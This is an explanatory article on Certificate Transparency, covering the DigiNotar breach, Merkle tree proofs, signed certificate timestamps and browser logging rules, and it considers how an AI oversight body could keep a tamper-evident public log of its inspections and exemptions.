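# Append-only verifiable logs: Certificate Transparency and the accountability of AI oversight

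## Why web certificates needed a public record

An append-only verifiable log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or delete one without leaving evidence that outsiders can check. Certificate Transparency, the largest system of such logs, records the certificates that web browsers use to tell a real website from an impostor. Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed it in November 2011, three months after the public learned that a break-in at a Dutch company had let someone intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. Related designs record encryption keys and software releases.

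An oversight body is a public or international authority that inspects AI developers and can exempt them from rules. It would ordinarily keep the record of its own acts. Could it keep that record in a verifiable log, so that outsiders would notice if an inspection or exemption were backdated or missing?

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Certificate Transparency uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who wrote down a document's hash last year can check whether a copy matches the original without having kept the original.

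A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes a signature on a message with a secret private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the message. If the message changes at all after signing, even from "hello" to "Hello", the check fails. The signer cannot take a signature back once others have a copy, so a signed false statement is good evidence against the signer.

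When a browser opens a website over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, it receives a public key and must check whether the key belongs to the site or to someone who has diverted the connection. It does this using a certificate, a statement that binds a domain name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to make such statements. The Certificate Transparency website describes the usual procedure. The site's owner generates a key pair and sends the CA a request containing the public key. Before signing the certificate, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a random value in the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. Browsers come with a list of root certificates, and they accept a site's certificate if they can follow a chain of signatures from it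 to one of the roots.

This check does not tie a domain to a particular CA. Laurie (2014) observed in *Certificate Transparency* that browsers had come to trust several hundred CAs, any of which can vouch for any domain name. A bank that buys its certificate from a careful CA is therefore not protected from a careless one, because browsers trust both equally.

The bank would also have no way of knowing about the false certificate, because an impostor shows it only to the people whose connections it has diverted. In notes for a talk, *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Langley wrote that he knew which certificates for google.com were real but could not know that there were no others. He remarked that a company's public key, unlike its address and directors, is not on the public record.

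### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the events almost by the hour.

An intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the network segment holding its CA servers on 1 July. The intruder began trying to sign certificates on 2 July, and at 13:05 on 10 July a server signed one covering all of Google's subdomains. By midnight that server had signed 85 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when its staff repaired a broken daily test and the test showed a mismatch between the certificates issued and back-office records. According to Fox-IT's interim report,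 *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the incident. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, an omission that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised in *Operation Black Tulip*.

One certificate for Google's subdomains had escaped the search. From 4 August someone used it on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and its users in Iran. Many browsers ask the issuing CA whether a certificate is still valid, and Fox-IT used DigiNotar's records of those requests to estimate the extent of the interception. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, and 95% of the requests originated in Iran. The investigators call the number of addresses a very rough guide to the number of people affected,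 since users share addresses and older browsers don't send these requests. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had refused to open the site. The post came 49 days after the first false signature, and DigiNotar had known of the break-in for 40 of those days. It revoked the certificate on 29 August.

Luck played a large part in the discovery. Chrome flagged the false certificate because Google, which makes the browser and owned the targeted site, had built in a list of the keys acceptable for its own domains. Most site owners had no such arrangement with any browser maker. Other false certificates named Facebook, Skype, Twitter and the CIA. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought it plausible that the attacker had used other certificates against smaller groups whom nobody identified.

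The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. According to Laurie, revoking its root certificates meant, among other things, that the Dutch temporarily could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or buy electricity on the international market.

DigiNotar's own records did little to establish what had happened. The CA software wrote its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and logging on one of them had stopped for eight hours on 2 July. Investigators also found that someone had deleted database records. They could therefore draw no firm conclusions from suspicious log entries, and none at all from their absence. Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates from the surviving log lines but never found 198 of the certificates themselves. The serial number of the certificate used in Iran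 was missing from the CA's records, and investigators found it only in a deleted file they recovered. Browsers that checked that number had received the response "good", because the standard for such servers prescribed this response for any number the CA had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of.

The intruder could also have made certificates backdated to before the break-in that browsers could not distinguish from genuine ones. Because nobody could tell genuine old certificates from backdated forgeries, Fox-IT concluded that no certificates from the affected servers deserved trust, whatever their dates.

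### The proposal

*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 22 November 2011) aimed to make it impossible, "or at least very difficult", for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the domain owner's knowledge. Langley announced the plan a week later in *Certificate Transparency* (ImperialViolet, 2011). He argued that a site is the only real authority on which certificates are valid for it, so the set of certificates should be public and the site should judge which are valid.

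The simplest way to create a public record would be to ask every CA to publish a list of the certificates it has signed. Langley considered this in his 2012 notes and found it useful only where a CA is honestly mistaken. An intruder who can delete a certificate from the CA's database, as DigiNotar's intruder could, can also keep it off the CA's list. Laurie and Langley therefore put the list outside the CA's control and gave browsers a reason to require it. If browsers reject every certificate that lacks proof of logging, an intruder must either submit the false certificate to a log, where the domain's real owner can see it, or hold a certificate that does not work.

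Laurie reviewed the alternatives in 2014. One was pinning, the list of acceptable keys that had protected Google's users. If a pinned site loses its key, it stays unreachable until the pin expires or its owner persuades the browser maker to change it. Notary services scan the web and report whether they have seen a certificate before, so a site that has just renewed its certificate looks like an impostor. Putting keys into cryptographically signed DNS records shifts the trust to domain registries and registrars, whose security record Laurie thought worse than that of the CAs. He was judging rivals to his own design, so his ranking deserves some caution. But his objection to pinning is hard to escape for a scheme meant to cover every site, because few sites have direct contact with a browser maker.

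### Who does what

Certificate Transparency divides the work among four parties. The certificate authority (CA) signs certificates and, in practice, submits most of them for logging, though anyone may submit one. The log operator accepts any certificate whose chain of signatures leads to a known root, without judging whether the CA should have issued it. It keeps the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets it later prove what the log contains. A monitor reads all the entries and looks for certificates that should not have been issued. Google can run a monitor for its own domains, and a small shop can subscribe to one run by someone else. The relying party, which on the web is the browser, decides whether to accept a certificate.

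A browser has to decide at once whether to accept a certificate. It cannot consult a log before loading each page, because many networks block or delay connections to third parties. The log operator instead issues a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The website sends the SCT with its certificate, and the browser relies on that promise when it loads the page, leaving verification for later.

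### Omission, backdating and split views

Anyone who keeps a record for others can falsify it in at least three ways. DigiNotar's records had been falsified in one of these ways and could have been falsified in another.

An omission occurs when an act that should have been recorded is missing from the log. For example, the certificate used in Iran was missing from the CA's own database. Under Certificate Transparency, a CA can still fail to submit a certificate, and a log operator can still sign an SCT and then leave the certificate out. In the operator's case, the SCT is evidence of the omission, because anyone who holds it can demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and the operator won't be able to provide it.

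Backdating means claiming that a record was made earlier than it was. The date in a certificate is only the signer's assertion, which is why Fox-IT could not rely on the dates in DigiNotar's certificates. An append-only log gives outsiders evidence to check such a date against. If a monitor kept yesterday's copy of the log and the operator's signature on it, the monitor can prove that an entry inserted today was not there yesterday.

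A log presents a split view when it shows different histories to different people. Laurie warns that an operator could show browsers a version of the log that contains a false certificate, and show the site's owner a version without it. Each version can look orderly on its own, so people can find the fraud only by comparing what they have received. The designers have become less confident that split views will be caught. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the first published specification, called the logs "untrusted" and expected comparison to expose a split view efficiently. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, conceded that a log with inconsistent views can get around the specification's auditing mechanisms, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a remedy.

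None of this stops a CA from signing a false certificate, as the 2013 specification acknowledges. The design aims to make misbehaviour visible and show who was responsible. For instance, logs must store the whole chain of signatures up to the root, so that a CA cannot escape blame by submitting only part of it. Laurie and Langley worked through the possible cases in 2011. If a CA issues a false certificate and no log operator helps it, browsers reject the certificate because it has no proof of logging. If the certificate is logged, the domain's real owner can see it and have it revoked. If a log operator colludes and supplies a false proof, some users will be deceived for a time. But once somebody compares that proof with the public log, the operator's misconduct is established, and browser makers can permanently stop trusting the log.

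Exposing a false certificate does little for users who have already been deceived, and the threat of exposure deters only people with a reputation to lose, which the intruder at DigiNotar did not have there. Still, faster detection would have helped a lot. If browsers in July 2011 had required certificates to be logged and published within 24 hours, Google could have seen the false one by 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began. This assumes that the log was honest and that someone at Google was watching it.

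### The version in use

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued Laurie, Langley and Kasper's specification as the experimental RFC 6962 in June 2013. In December 2021 it published version 2.0, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, as RFC 9162, which is also experimental and formally replaces RFC 6962. Among other changes, version 2.0 uses a different format for announcing certificates to logs before CAs issue them and allows a choice of hash functions.

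In practice the web still runs on version 1. Even newly written log software such as Sunlight follows it, as participants noted in a Let's Encrypt forum thread, *Certificate Transparency versions and status of CTv2*. However, the way monitors download entries has changed. Let's Encrypt, a large CA that also operates logs, reported in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) that browsers had begun to accept logs with a newer and cheaper interface, the Static CT API. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, then announced that Let's Encrypt would close its older logs on 28 February 2026. This does not end version 1, because the newer interface keeps that version's SCTs and its tree of hashes. The older interface was also still in use in the spring of 2026, when a mailing-list post, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that Let's Encrypt had preferred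 the newer logs since 27 March, while several other large CAs, including Google's, were still using the older kind.

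## How a log proves that nothing was removed or changed

The tree of hashes lets a log operator prove, without sending anyone the whole log, that a particular entry is in the log and that everything the log contained on Monday is still there on Friday, unchanged and in the same order.

### A chain of hashes

A simpler structure can prove both, at a price. In a hash chain, the operator hashes the first entry, then hashes the result together with the second entry, and so on. If X(i) is the entry at position i, the value of the chain at that point is

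```
C(i) = HASH(C(i−1) || X(i))
```

where || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. Each value depends on every entry up to that point, so an auditor who wrote down the latest value on Monday has a fingerprint of the whole log as it then was. On Friday the operator sends her the entries added since, and she continues the chain from Monday's value. If she arrives at the value the operator now publishes, nothing before Monday has changed.

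Someone checking a hash chain can't skip any entries, even if she cares about only one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that to prove a randomly chosen event is in a chain of 80 million events, the operator would have to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB at 20 bytes each. With their tree-based prototype, the proof took 3 KB.

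### Building the tree

Ralph Merkle introduced trees of hashes in his 1979 doctoral thesis, as part of a signature scheme. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which explains the design that Certificate Transparency uses, says Crosby and Wallach's key advance was a short proof that one log is the beginning of a longer one.

Version 2.0 of the Certificate Transparency specification, by Laurie and colleagues, defines the tree recursively. The hash of a log with a single entry d is

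```
HASH(0x00 || d)
```

A log with n entries, where n is more than one, splits into two parts. The first part holds as many entries as the largest power of two smaller than n, and the second part holds the rest. The hash of the whole log is

```
HASH(0x01 || left || right)
```

where "left" is the hash of the first part and "right" is the hash of the second, each computed by these same two rules. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one.

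The specification gives an example with seven entries, numbered here from 0 to 6. The largest power of two below seven is four, so entries 0 to 3 go to the left and entries 4 to 6 to the right. The left side then splits into two pairs, and the right side into a pair and a single entry.

```
                     root
                 /          \
             k                  l
          /     \            /     \
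        g         h        i         j
       / \       / \      / \        |
      a   b     c   d    e   f       |
      |   |     |   |    |   |       |
entry 0   1     2   3    4   5       6
```

The letters a to f and j stand for the hashes of single entries, so c is HASH(0x00 || entry 2). Each of the other letters stands for a hash of the two hashes below it, so h is HASH(0x01 || c || d). The hash at the top, HASH(0x01 || k || l), is the root hash. Computing it takes thirteen hash computations in total. The number of entries determines the shape of the tree, so any two people with the same seven entries in the same order will compute the same root hash.

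The prefixes stop an operator from passing off part of the tree as an entry. Without them, in a log of just the four entries under k, g would be HASH(a || b), h would be HASH(c || d), and k would be HASH(g || h). A dishonest operator could then claim that the log had only two entries, the 64-byte strings a || b and c || d. Hashing those supposed entries gives g and h, which combine to give k again, so one root hash would fit two different logs. With the prefixes, the hash input for an entry always begins with the byte 0x00, and the input for a combined hash with 0x01. The operator would then need to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

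When an eighth entry is added, its hash is combined with j, the result with i, and that result with k to give the new root hash. The hashes k, i and j remain unchanged in every later version of the tree. Only l and the old root hash are replaced, because they covered groups that were not yet full. An operator can therefore store the tree by appending hashes to a file, just under two per entry on average.

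### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose an auditor holds the root hash of the seven-entry log and wants to check that entry 3 is in it. The operator sends her an inclusion proof, which here consists of the three hashes c, g and l. She computes the rest herself:

```
d    = HASH(0x00 || entry 3)
h    = HASH(0x01 || c || d)
k    = HASH(0x01 || g || h)
root = HASH(0x01 || k || l)
```

If the last line gives the root hash she already holds, entry 3 is in the log. She can use the entry's position and the size of the log to work out whether each hash belongs on the left or the right. Entry 6 is closer to the top of the tree, so its proof contains only two hashes, i and k.

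The operator cannot make up three hashes that would let a false entry pass. Nobody can find a second input that produces the root hash, so the last line must have used the real k and l. For the same reason, k can only have come from the real g and h, h from the real c and d, and d from the real entry 3.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* includes a proof from a log he built for a public directory of encryption keys. The log had two entries at the time, so the proof contains only one hash in addition to the entry's position and the signed root hash. A user's program can check the proof without contacting the operator again.

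### Proving that the earlier entries are unchanged

Suppose the auditor writes down the root hash on Monday, when the log has three entries, and returns on Friday, when it has seven. Three entries split into a pair and a single entry, so Monday's root hash was HASH(0x01 || g || c). This hash doesn't appear in Friday's tree, because c now forms a pair with d. The operator must show how the two root hashes are related, using a consistency proof made up of c, d, g and l.

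The auditor first recomputes Monday's root hash and compares it with her note:

```
Monday's root = HASH(0x01 || g || c)
```

She then uses the same c and g, along with the other two hashes, to compute Friday's:

```
h             = HASH(0x01 || c || d)
k             = HASH(0x01 || g || h)
Friday's root = HASH(0x01 || k || l)
```

If both results match, Monday's three entries are still the first three entries on Friday. The hash g depends on entries 0 and 1, and c depends on entry 2. If the operator had altered entry 1 during the week, g would differ between Monday's tree and Friday's, and no single value of g would make both results match. Deleting entry 1 would also be detected, because entry 2 would move into its place and change g.

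To find the hashes it must send, the operator starts at the top of the larger tree and walks down towards the last of the old entries. At each fork it takes the hash on the side it does not enter. When it reaches a group made up entirely of old entries, it takes the hash of that group and stops. In the example this gives l, g, d and c. If Monday's log had contained four entries, the walk would have stopped at k. The auditor had already written down k as Monday's root hash, so the operator would only have needed to send l. With six entries on Monday, the proof would be i, j and k.

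*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes how a program can combine the two kinds of proof. The program stores the size and root hash of the latest log it has seen. When it receives an entry newer than that log, it fetches the current root hash and requires a consistency proof between the stored root hash and the current one. It checks the inclusion proof for the entry only after the consistency proof has been verified.

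### How long the proofs are

An inclusion proof contains at most one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and the number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up. A log with 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, therefore needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash. A consistency proof can be one hash longer than the longest inclusion proof, or up to 992 bytes for the same log.

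| Entries in the log | Longest inclusion proof in a tree | Average proof in a hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 hashes, 448 bytes | 5,000 hashes, 160 KB |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 500,000 hashes, 16 MB |
| 2^30 | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | 537 million hashes, 17 GB |

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to record what AI agents do on a user's own computer. It reports a measured inclusion proof size of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which agrees with the first row.

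Hash chains take less computation to write, since each new entry needs only one hash however long the log is. Crosby and Wallach call this advantage fleeting, because the extra work of checking far exceeds the computation saved as soon as auditors begin. They also looked at skip lists, which add links that jump over many entries. Those links create several routes to the same entry, and an auditor must check that the routes agree. A new auditor can only do this by reading the entire log.

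A tree's smaller proofs would hardly matter to an oversight body. It might take many years to record 10,000 inspections and exemptions, and even then the average chain proof would be smaller than a typical photograph. Crosby and Wallach accept that chains are workable where there are few events, or where every auditor reads every event anyway. The better reason to choose a tree is that the software already exists. Valsorda added a tree-based log to his key directory with about 250 lines of code, because published libraries provided most of what he needed.

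Operators of large logs can let clients assemble the proofs themselves. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* suggests publishing the hashes in fixed blocks called tiles, from which each client picks the hashes it needs. In a log of 100 million records, a client would download about 24 KB for a typical proof instead of less than 1 KB. In return, the operator only has to serve files that never change once they are full, and ordinary web caches can store them.

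### What the signature on a checkpoint adds

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't need signatures, because a calculation shows whether they are correct. The operator signs only the root hash and the size of the log, in a statement called a checkpoint. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a format used by many newer logs, requires three lines of text above the signature: the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. Certificate Transparency's version, the signed tree head, also includes the time.

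Without the signature, the operator could claim that an auditor who complained had invented Monday's root hash. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* forbids an operator to sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, so anyone who holds two such signed checkpoints has evidence that the operator broke this rule.

The simplest evidence against the operator is two signed checkpoints with the same size but different root hashes. If the sizes differ, the auditor also needs a copy of the entries. She can then show that all seven entries produce Friday's signed root hash but the first three do not produce Monday's, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The operator's only remaining defense is that someone else had taken over its systems.

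This evidence exists only if someone who does not control the log kept Monday's checkpoint. A person who controls the log's computer can change entry 1 and recompute every hash that depends on it, and the resulting tree will be internally consistent. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the machine can stop the recording program, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree, and that the system does not yet defend against this. An oversight body's log would be no better protected if the body kept its checkpoints to itself.

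Someone also has to audit the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will audit a given checkpoint, since the operator can then tamper with whatever that checkpoint covers. They allow auditors to check a random sample, reasoning that an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. If auditors check one checkpoint in ten, an operator who contradicts fifty of them has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of escaping detection. But an official who wants to remove one embarrassing record may only need to contradict one checkpoint, and would have a 90% chance of escaping. An oversight body should therefore have all its checkpoints audited, which would take little work at the rate it adds entries.

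### What the proofs leave open

The proofs do not show that an entry is true. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client could insert garbage, and the operator could prove that it was in the log. If an inspector files a report of a visit to an AI developer that never took place, the report will have a valid inclusion proof, but the inspector can't secretly replace it later with a different report.

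The proofs do not show that everything was submitted. Crosby and Wallach's guarantee applies only after an event has been correctly inserted. A short proof that one entry is in the log also shows nothing about the other entries. Valsorda points out that his inclusion proofs show that a key is in the log but not that it is the latest one for that email address. Similarly, a developer could prove that an oversight body had granted it an exemption without mentioning a later entry that withdrew the exemption. Anyone who read the whole log would find the withdrawal.

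Crosby and Wallach describe a partial solution to the problem of having to read the whole log. The person who submits an entry can mark it, for example as an exemption. Every combined hash above a marked entry then carries the mark too, and the operator includes the marks in what it hashes. The operator can list all the marked entries and prove that the list is complete by showing that the omitted parts of the tree carry no mark. This only works if the operator chose the kinds of mark when it started the log and submitters marked their entries correctly.

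A valid proof also doesn't rule out a split view, because an operator can keep two trees, each consistent with its own past.

The checkpoint may also be out of date. Last month's checkpoint still has a valid signature today, so an operator that wants to hide a new entry from a monitor can keep serving the old one. The first version of Valsorda's monitoring program did not guard against this. He suggests fixing it with about 15 lines of code that check the timestamps that outside parties add when they countersign a checkpoint.

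Certificate Transparency puts a timestamp in each signed tree head, and the operator may not serve one older than the log's maximum delay for adding a certificate. The operator can still take the full delay to add a false certificate and then, for almost as long again, serve a signed tree head from before the certificate was added. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that someone could use a false certificate for up to twice the delay, usually 48 hours, before auditors can find it.

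## How browsers compel authorities to log certificates

Browsers make certificate authorities log their certificates by rejecting any that arrive without signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). For this to work, the SCTs must reach the browser with the certificate, and a log operator must see what it is promising to publish before it signs an SCT.

### From request to use

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a CA for a certificate. The CA wants to put the SCTs inside the certificate so that the shop's web server can send them without special software. But the CA can't add anything to a certificate after signing it, because that would invalidate the signature, and a log operator can't issue an SCT until it has the certificate's contents. The Certificate Transparency website calls this a deadlock.

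To get SCTs before it issues the final certificate, the CA first makes a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, except that it lacks the SCTs and carries an extra marker called the poison extension. Browsers reject any certificate with this marker, so nobody can use a precertificate to run a website. The CA signs the precertificate and sends it to two or more logs. Under Laurie, Langley and Kasper's 2013 specification, wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the final certificate, so a CA can't excuse a bad log entry by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

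Each log operator checks the precertificate's chain of signatures and immediately returns an SCT. The SCT contains the log's ID, a timestamp, and a signature covering the timestamp and the certificate's contents without the poison extension. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the shop.

When a customer visits the shop, her browser removes the SCTs from its copy of the certificate. This leaves exactly what the log operators signed, so the browser can check each SCT without contacting anyone, using the log's public key, which it already has.

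A web server can also send SCTs separately when it sets up the connection, which lets the site's owner replace them without getting a new certificate. However, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* notes that most servers don't support this and advises CAs to embed SCTs in their certificates.

### Why an SCT is not a proof

By 10:01 the shop may be using its new certificate, although neither log contains it yet. The log operators must add the entry to their trees within the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. According to the Certificate Transparency website, this delay gives operators time to fix a fault before browsers exclude their logs, and helps keep logs from holding up the issuing of certificates.

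An SCT does not show that the certificate is in the log, because signing one requires only the log's private key. A browser could request an inclusion proof once the merge delay had passed, but the request would reveal to the log operator which site the user had visited. Google's engineers considered this disclosure unacceptable in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, the design document for a system that instead checks some users' SCTs through Google. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari all accept certificates without checking inclusion themselves.

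A CA and two log operators could therefore agree to produce a certificate that browsers accept but no monitor sees. Hardenize, a security company, pointed out that this would take fewer participants if the CA ran one of the logs, as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt do. It added that all of them might be in one country, whose government could compel them to cooperate.

Chrome used to guard against such collusion by requiring an SCT from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 would instead need SCTs from logs run by at least two different operators, neither of which had to be Google. Other companies' logs could then meet Chrome's requirement on their own, but Google would no longer have a copy of every certificate in a log it controlled.

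### What Chrome, Safari and Firefox require

The three browsers now have nearly the same rules for SCTs inside certificates.

| Browser | SCTs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days | SCTs if it is valid for longer | Different operators | Start of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2 | 3 | At least 2 | Certificates issued after 30 April 2018 |
| Safari | 2 | 3 | At least 2 | Certificates issued from 15 October 2018 |
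| Firefox | 2 | 3 | At least 2 | Version 135 on desktop computers (early 2025), version 145 on Android (late 2025) |

The Chrome figures come from Google's policy and its introduction to Certificate Transparency in Chrome. Apple announced the current Safari numbers for certificates valid from 21 April 2021. Apple states the operator rule as a cap, counting at most one SCT per operator when two are required and at most two per operator when three are required. DigiCert (2018) reported Safari's starting date and said that Apple would not apply the rule to older certificates.

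Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* describes the Firefox requirement as "essentially, 2 SCTs". The fuller rule in the table comes from Treitz and Künnemann. The Android version comes from Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026), which places the desktop change in version 136, one version later than Mozilla originally announced.

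An SCT counts only if it comes from a log on the browser maker's approved list. To join Apple's list, an operator must keep its log available 99% of the time, accept certificates from every CA that Apple trusts, add each certificate within the promised delay and never show conflicting versions of the log. Apple monitors the log before and after approving it, and can remove it at its own discretion.

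Removing a log from a browser's approved list would cause trouble for sites whose certificates already contain SCTs from that log, because the owners can't change those SCTs without replacing the certificates. So Chrome and Safari still count embedded SCTs from a retired log if the operator issued them before the retirement date, but at least one of the certificate's SCTs must come from a log the browser currently approves.

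Requiring an SCT from a current log also partly protects against backdating. Someone who stole a retired log's key could sign an SCT today and date it to last year, when browsers still trusted the log. The browser could not detect the false date, but it would still require an SCT from a current log, whose key the thief would not have.

### Why CAs comply

Under Google's policy, issuing an unlogged certificate is neither mis-issuance nor a breach of Chrome's rules for CAs, but the certificate "will simply fail to validate". Google does not have to find the certificate, prove that the CA intended to hide it or decide on a penalty. The CA's customer will discover the problem as soon as somebody opens the site in Chrome.

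CAs responded to this pressure before it covered every certificate. Chrome first required logging for Extended Validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the identity of the organisation behind the site. According to DigiCert, all major CAs were logging these certificates by January 2015. Chrome later required logging for certificates issued by Symantec, as Mozilla's developer documentation notes, and in 2018 extended the rule to all publicly trusted CAs.

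Firefox did not enforce logging on any platform until 2025, but CAs had little reason to offer unlogged certificates just for Firefox users. Site owners were unlikely to buy certificates that failed in Chrome and Safari. When Mozilla introduced its own rule, it could tell site owners that any site working in those two browsers should also work in Firefox.

It took only one or two popular browsers refusing unlogged certificates to change what CAs sell, but this protected only the people who used those browsers. An intruder who controlled a CA could still have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users on desktop before version 135 and on Android before version 145. The rule doesn't protect anyone still running an older version.

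Current browsers also leave some certificates unchecked. Without a recent list of approved logs, Chrome would reject good certificates that carry SCTs from new logs, so a copy of Chrome that has had no fresh list for 70 days stops enforcing the rule altogether. A government that blocked Chrome's updates for that long would therefore also disable the check.

Google's rules do not cover CAs that an organisation has installed on its own computers. Apple lets administrators relax the requirement for internal servers whose existence they can't reveal in a public log. Both exceptions apply only to devices configured in advance, so a CA can't use them for certificates meant for the general public.

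An oversight body could make its exemptions depend on logging in the same way. It would send the text of an exemption to a log, receive a signed receipt, and include the receipt in the final document. If the officials who enforce the rules refused to honour an exemption without a receipt, an AI developer would have a strong reason to make sure its exemption was logged. The arrangement suits inspections less well, because a developer that has failed an inspection gains nothing by showing anyone the report, and would be refused nothing if the report lacked a receipt.

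### The size of the system and its newer logs

Treitz and Künnemann report that hundreds of CAs together issue tens of millions of certificates a day. Even ten million a day would be 3.65 billion a year. Each certificate needs SCTs from at least two logs, so the logs would together gain at least 7.3 billion entries a year.

Few organisations run these logs. Treitz and Künnemann count seven trusted "loggers" for Chrome, seven for Firefox and eight for Safari. They appear to be counting operators, not logs, as operators commonly divide their certificates among several logs by expiry date. Browser users once had to trust every one of several hundred CAs. They now have some protection from them, but it depends on these few operators, two of which would be enough to help a CA hide a certificate.

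The volume of entries makes logs expensive to run. Under the 2013 specification, the operator's server must compute a response to each request for entries or proofs. The newer Static CT API avoids this work by publishing the log as tiles.

Apple allows logs of the older type a merge delay of up to 24 hours but limits those of the newer type to one minute. If its operator keeps this promise, a newer log adds a false certificate to its tree within a minute of issuing the SCT.

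### Merkle Tree Certificates

A proposed replacement would give the browser an inclusion proof in place of the promise. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, reverse the usual order of work. At present a CA signs a certificate or precertificate and then submits it to someone else's log. Under their design, the CA issues a certificate by adding an entry to a log of its own:

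1. The CA checks the applicant's control of the domain and adds an entry describing the certificate to its log.
2. It signs the log's new root hash. This signature states that the CA issued every entry in the tree.
3. It submits the log to outside parties called cosigners, who check that it only adds entries and then sign the root hash too.
4. The site's owner downloads a certificate made up of the entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures of the CA and the cosigners.

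The browser uses the entry and the proof to compute the root hash, then checks the signatures on it. In practice the CA and cosigners may sign the root of a smaller part of the tree, which makes the proof shorter. The certificate contains no SCTs. Its owner can't use it until the entry is in the tree, whereas today she can use a certificate before the logs have added it.

The main motive for the change is the size of signatures. Engineers want to replace today's signatures with ones that a future quantum computer could not forge, but the replacements are much larger. One of the new methods, ML-DSA-44, produces 2,420-byte signatures, while today's can be as small as 64 bytes. A certificate with two SCTs needs three signatures, one from the CA and two from log operators, so the total would grow from 192 to 7,260 bytes.

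Merkle Tree Certificates can avoid most of this overhead. A browser can download root hashes for parts of the tree in advance, and a site can then send it a certificate with an inclusion proof and no signatures. For a part containing a million entries, the proof would take 640 bytes. This shorter form becomes available only some time after the CA issues the certificate, and it works only in browsers that have the latest root hashes. Other browsers need the longer form, which includes signatures.

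Let's Encrypt says that under this system a certificate "cannot exist outside the Merkle tree", and mathematically, this is true. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that a CA cannot issue a certificate without including it in a public tree, but mathematically, the tree does not have to be public. A CA could build a separate tree containing a false certificate, sign its root hash and show it only to the intended victim, and the inclusion proof would still be valid.

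The victim's browser might or might not accept the certificate, depending on which cosigners it required and whether those cosigners kept and published copies of the log. Benjamin and colleagues make such copying optional for cosigners in general. Laurie and Langley had separated the log from the CA, but in this design the CA runs the log, so outside signatures have to make up for the lost separation. An oversight body that logged its own acts would need outside signatures for the same reason.

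Merkle Tree Certificates were still experimental in the autumn of 2026. Google and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for many sites, were testing them on real connections. The test included about 1,000 certificates, according to Ahmed in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome*, and each had an ordinary certificate as a backup. Let's Encrypt aimed to open a test service by the end of 2026 and have a full service ready in 2027.

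Cloudflare has set up a CA that is due to issue Merkle Tree Certificates from early 2027. According to Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, it has applied to four root programmes, which decide which CAs browsers and operating systems trust. Google plans to invite established log operators to help start the public system in the first quarter of 2027, and to open a separate list of trusted CAs for the new certificates in the third quarter. It has no immediate plan to let publicly trusted CAs use quantum-resistant signatures in ordinary certificates. A CA that wants to sell quantum-resistant certificates for Chrome users will therefore have to adopt Merkle Tree Certificates, which make logging part of issuing.

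## How monitors find wrongly issued certificates, and why they miss some

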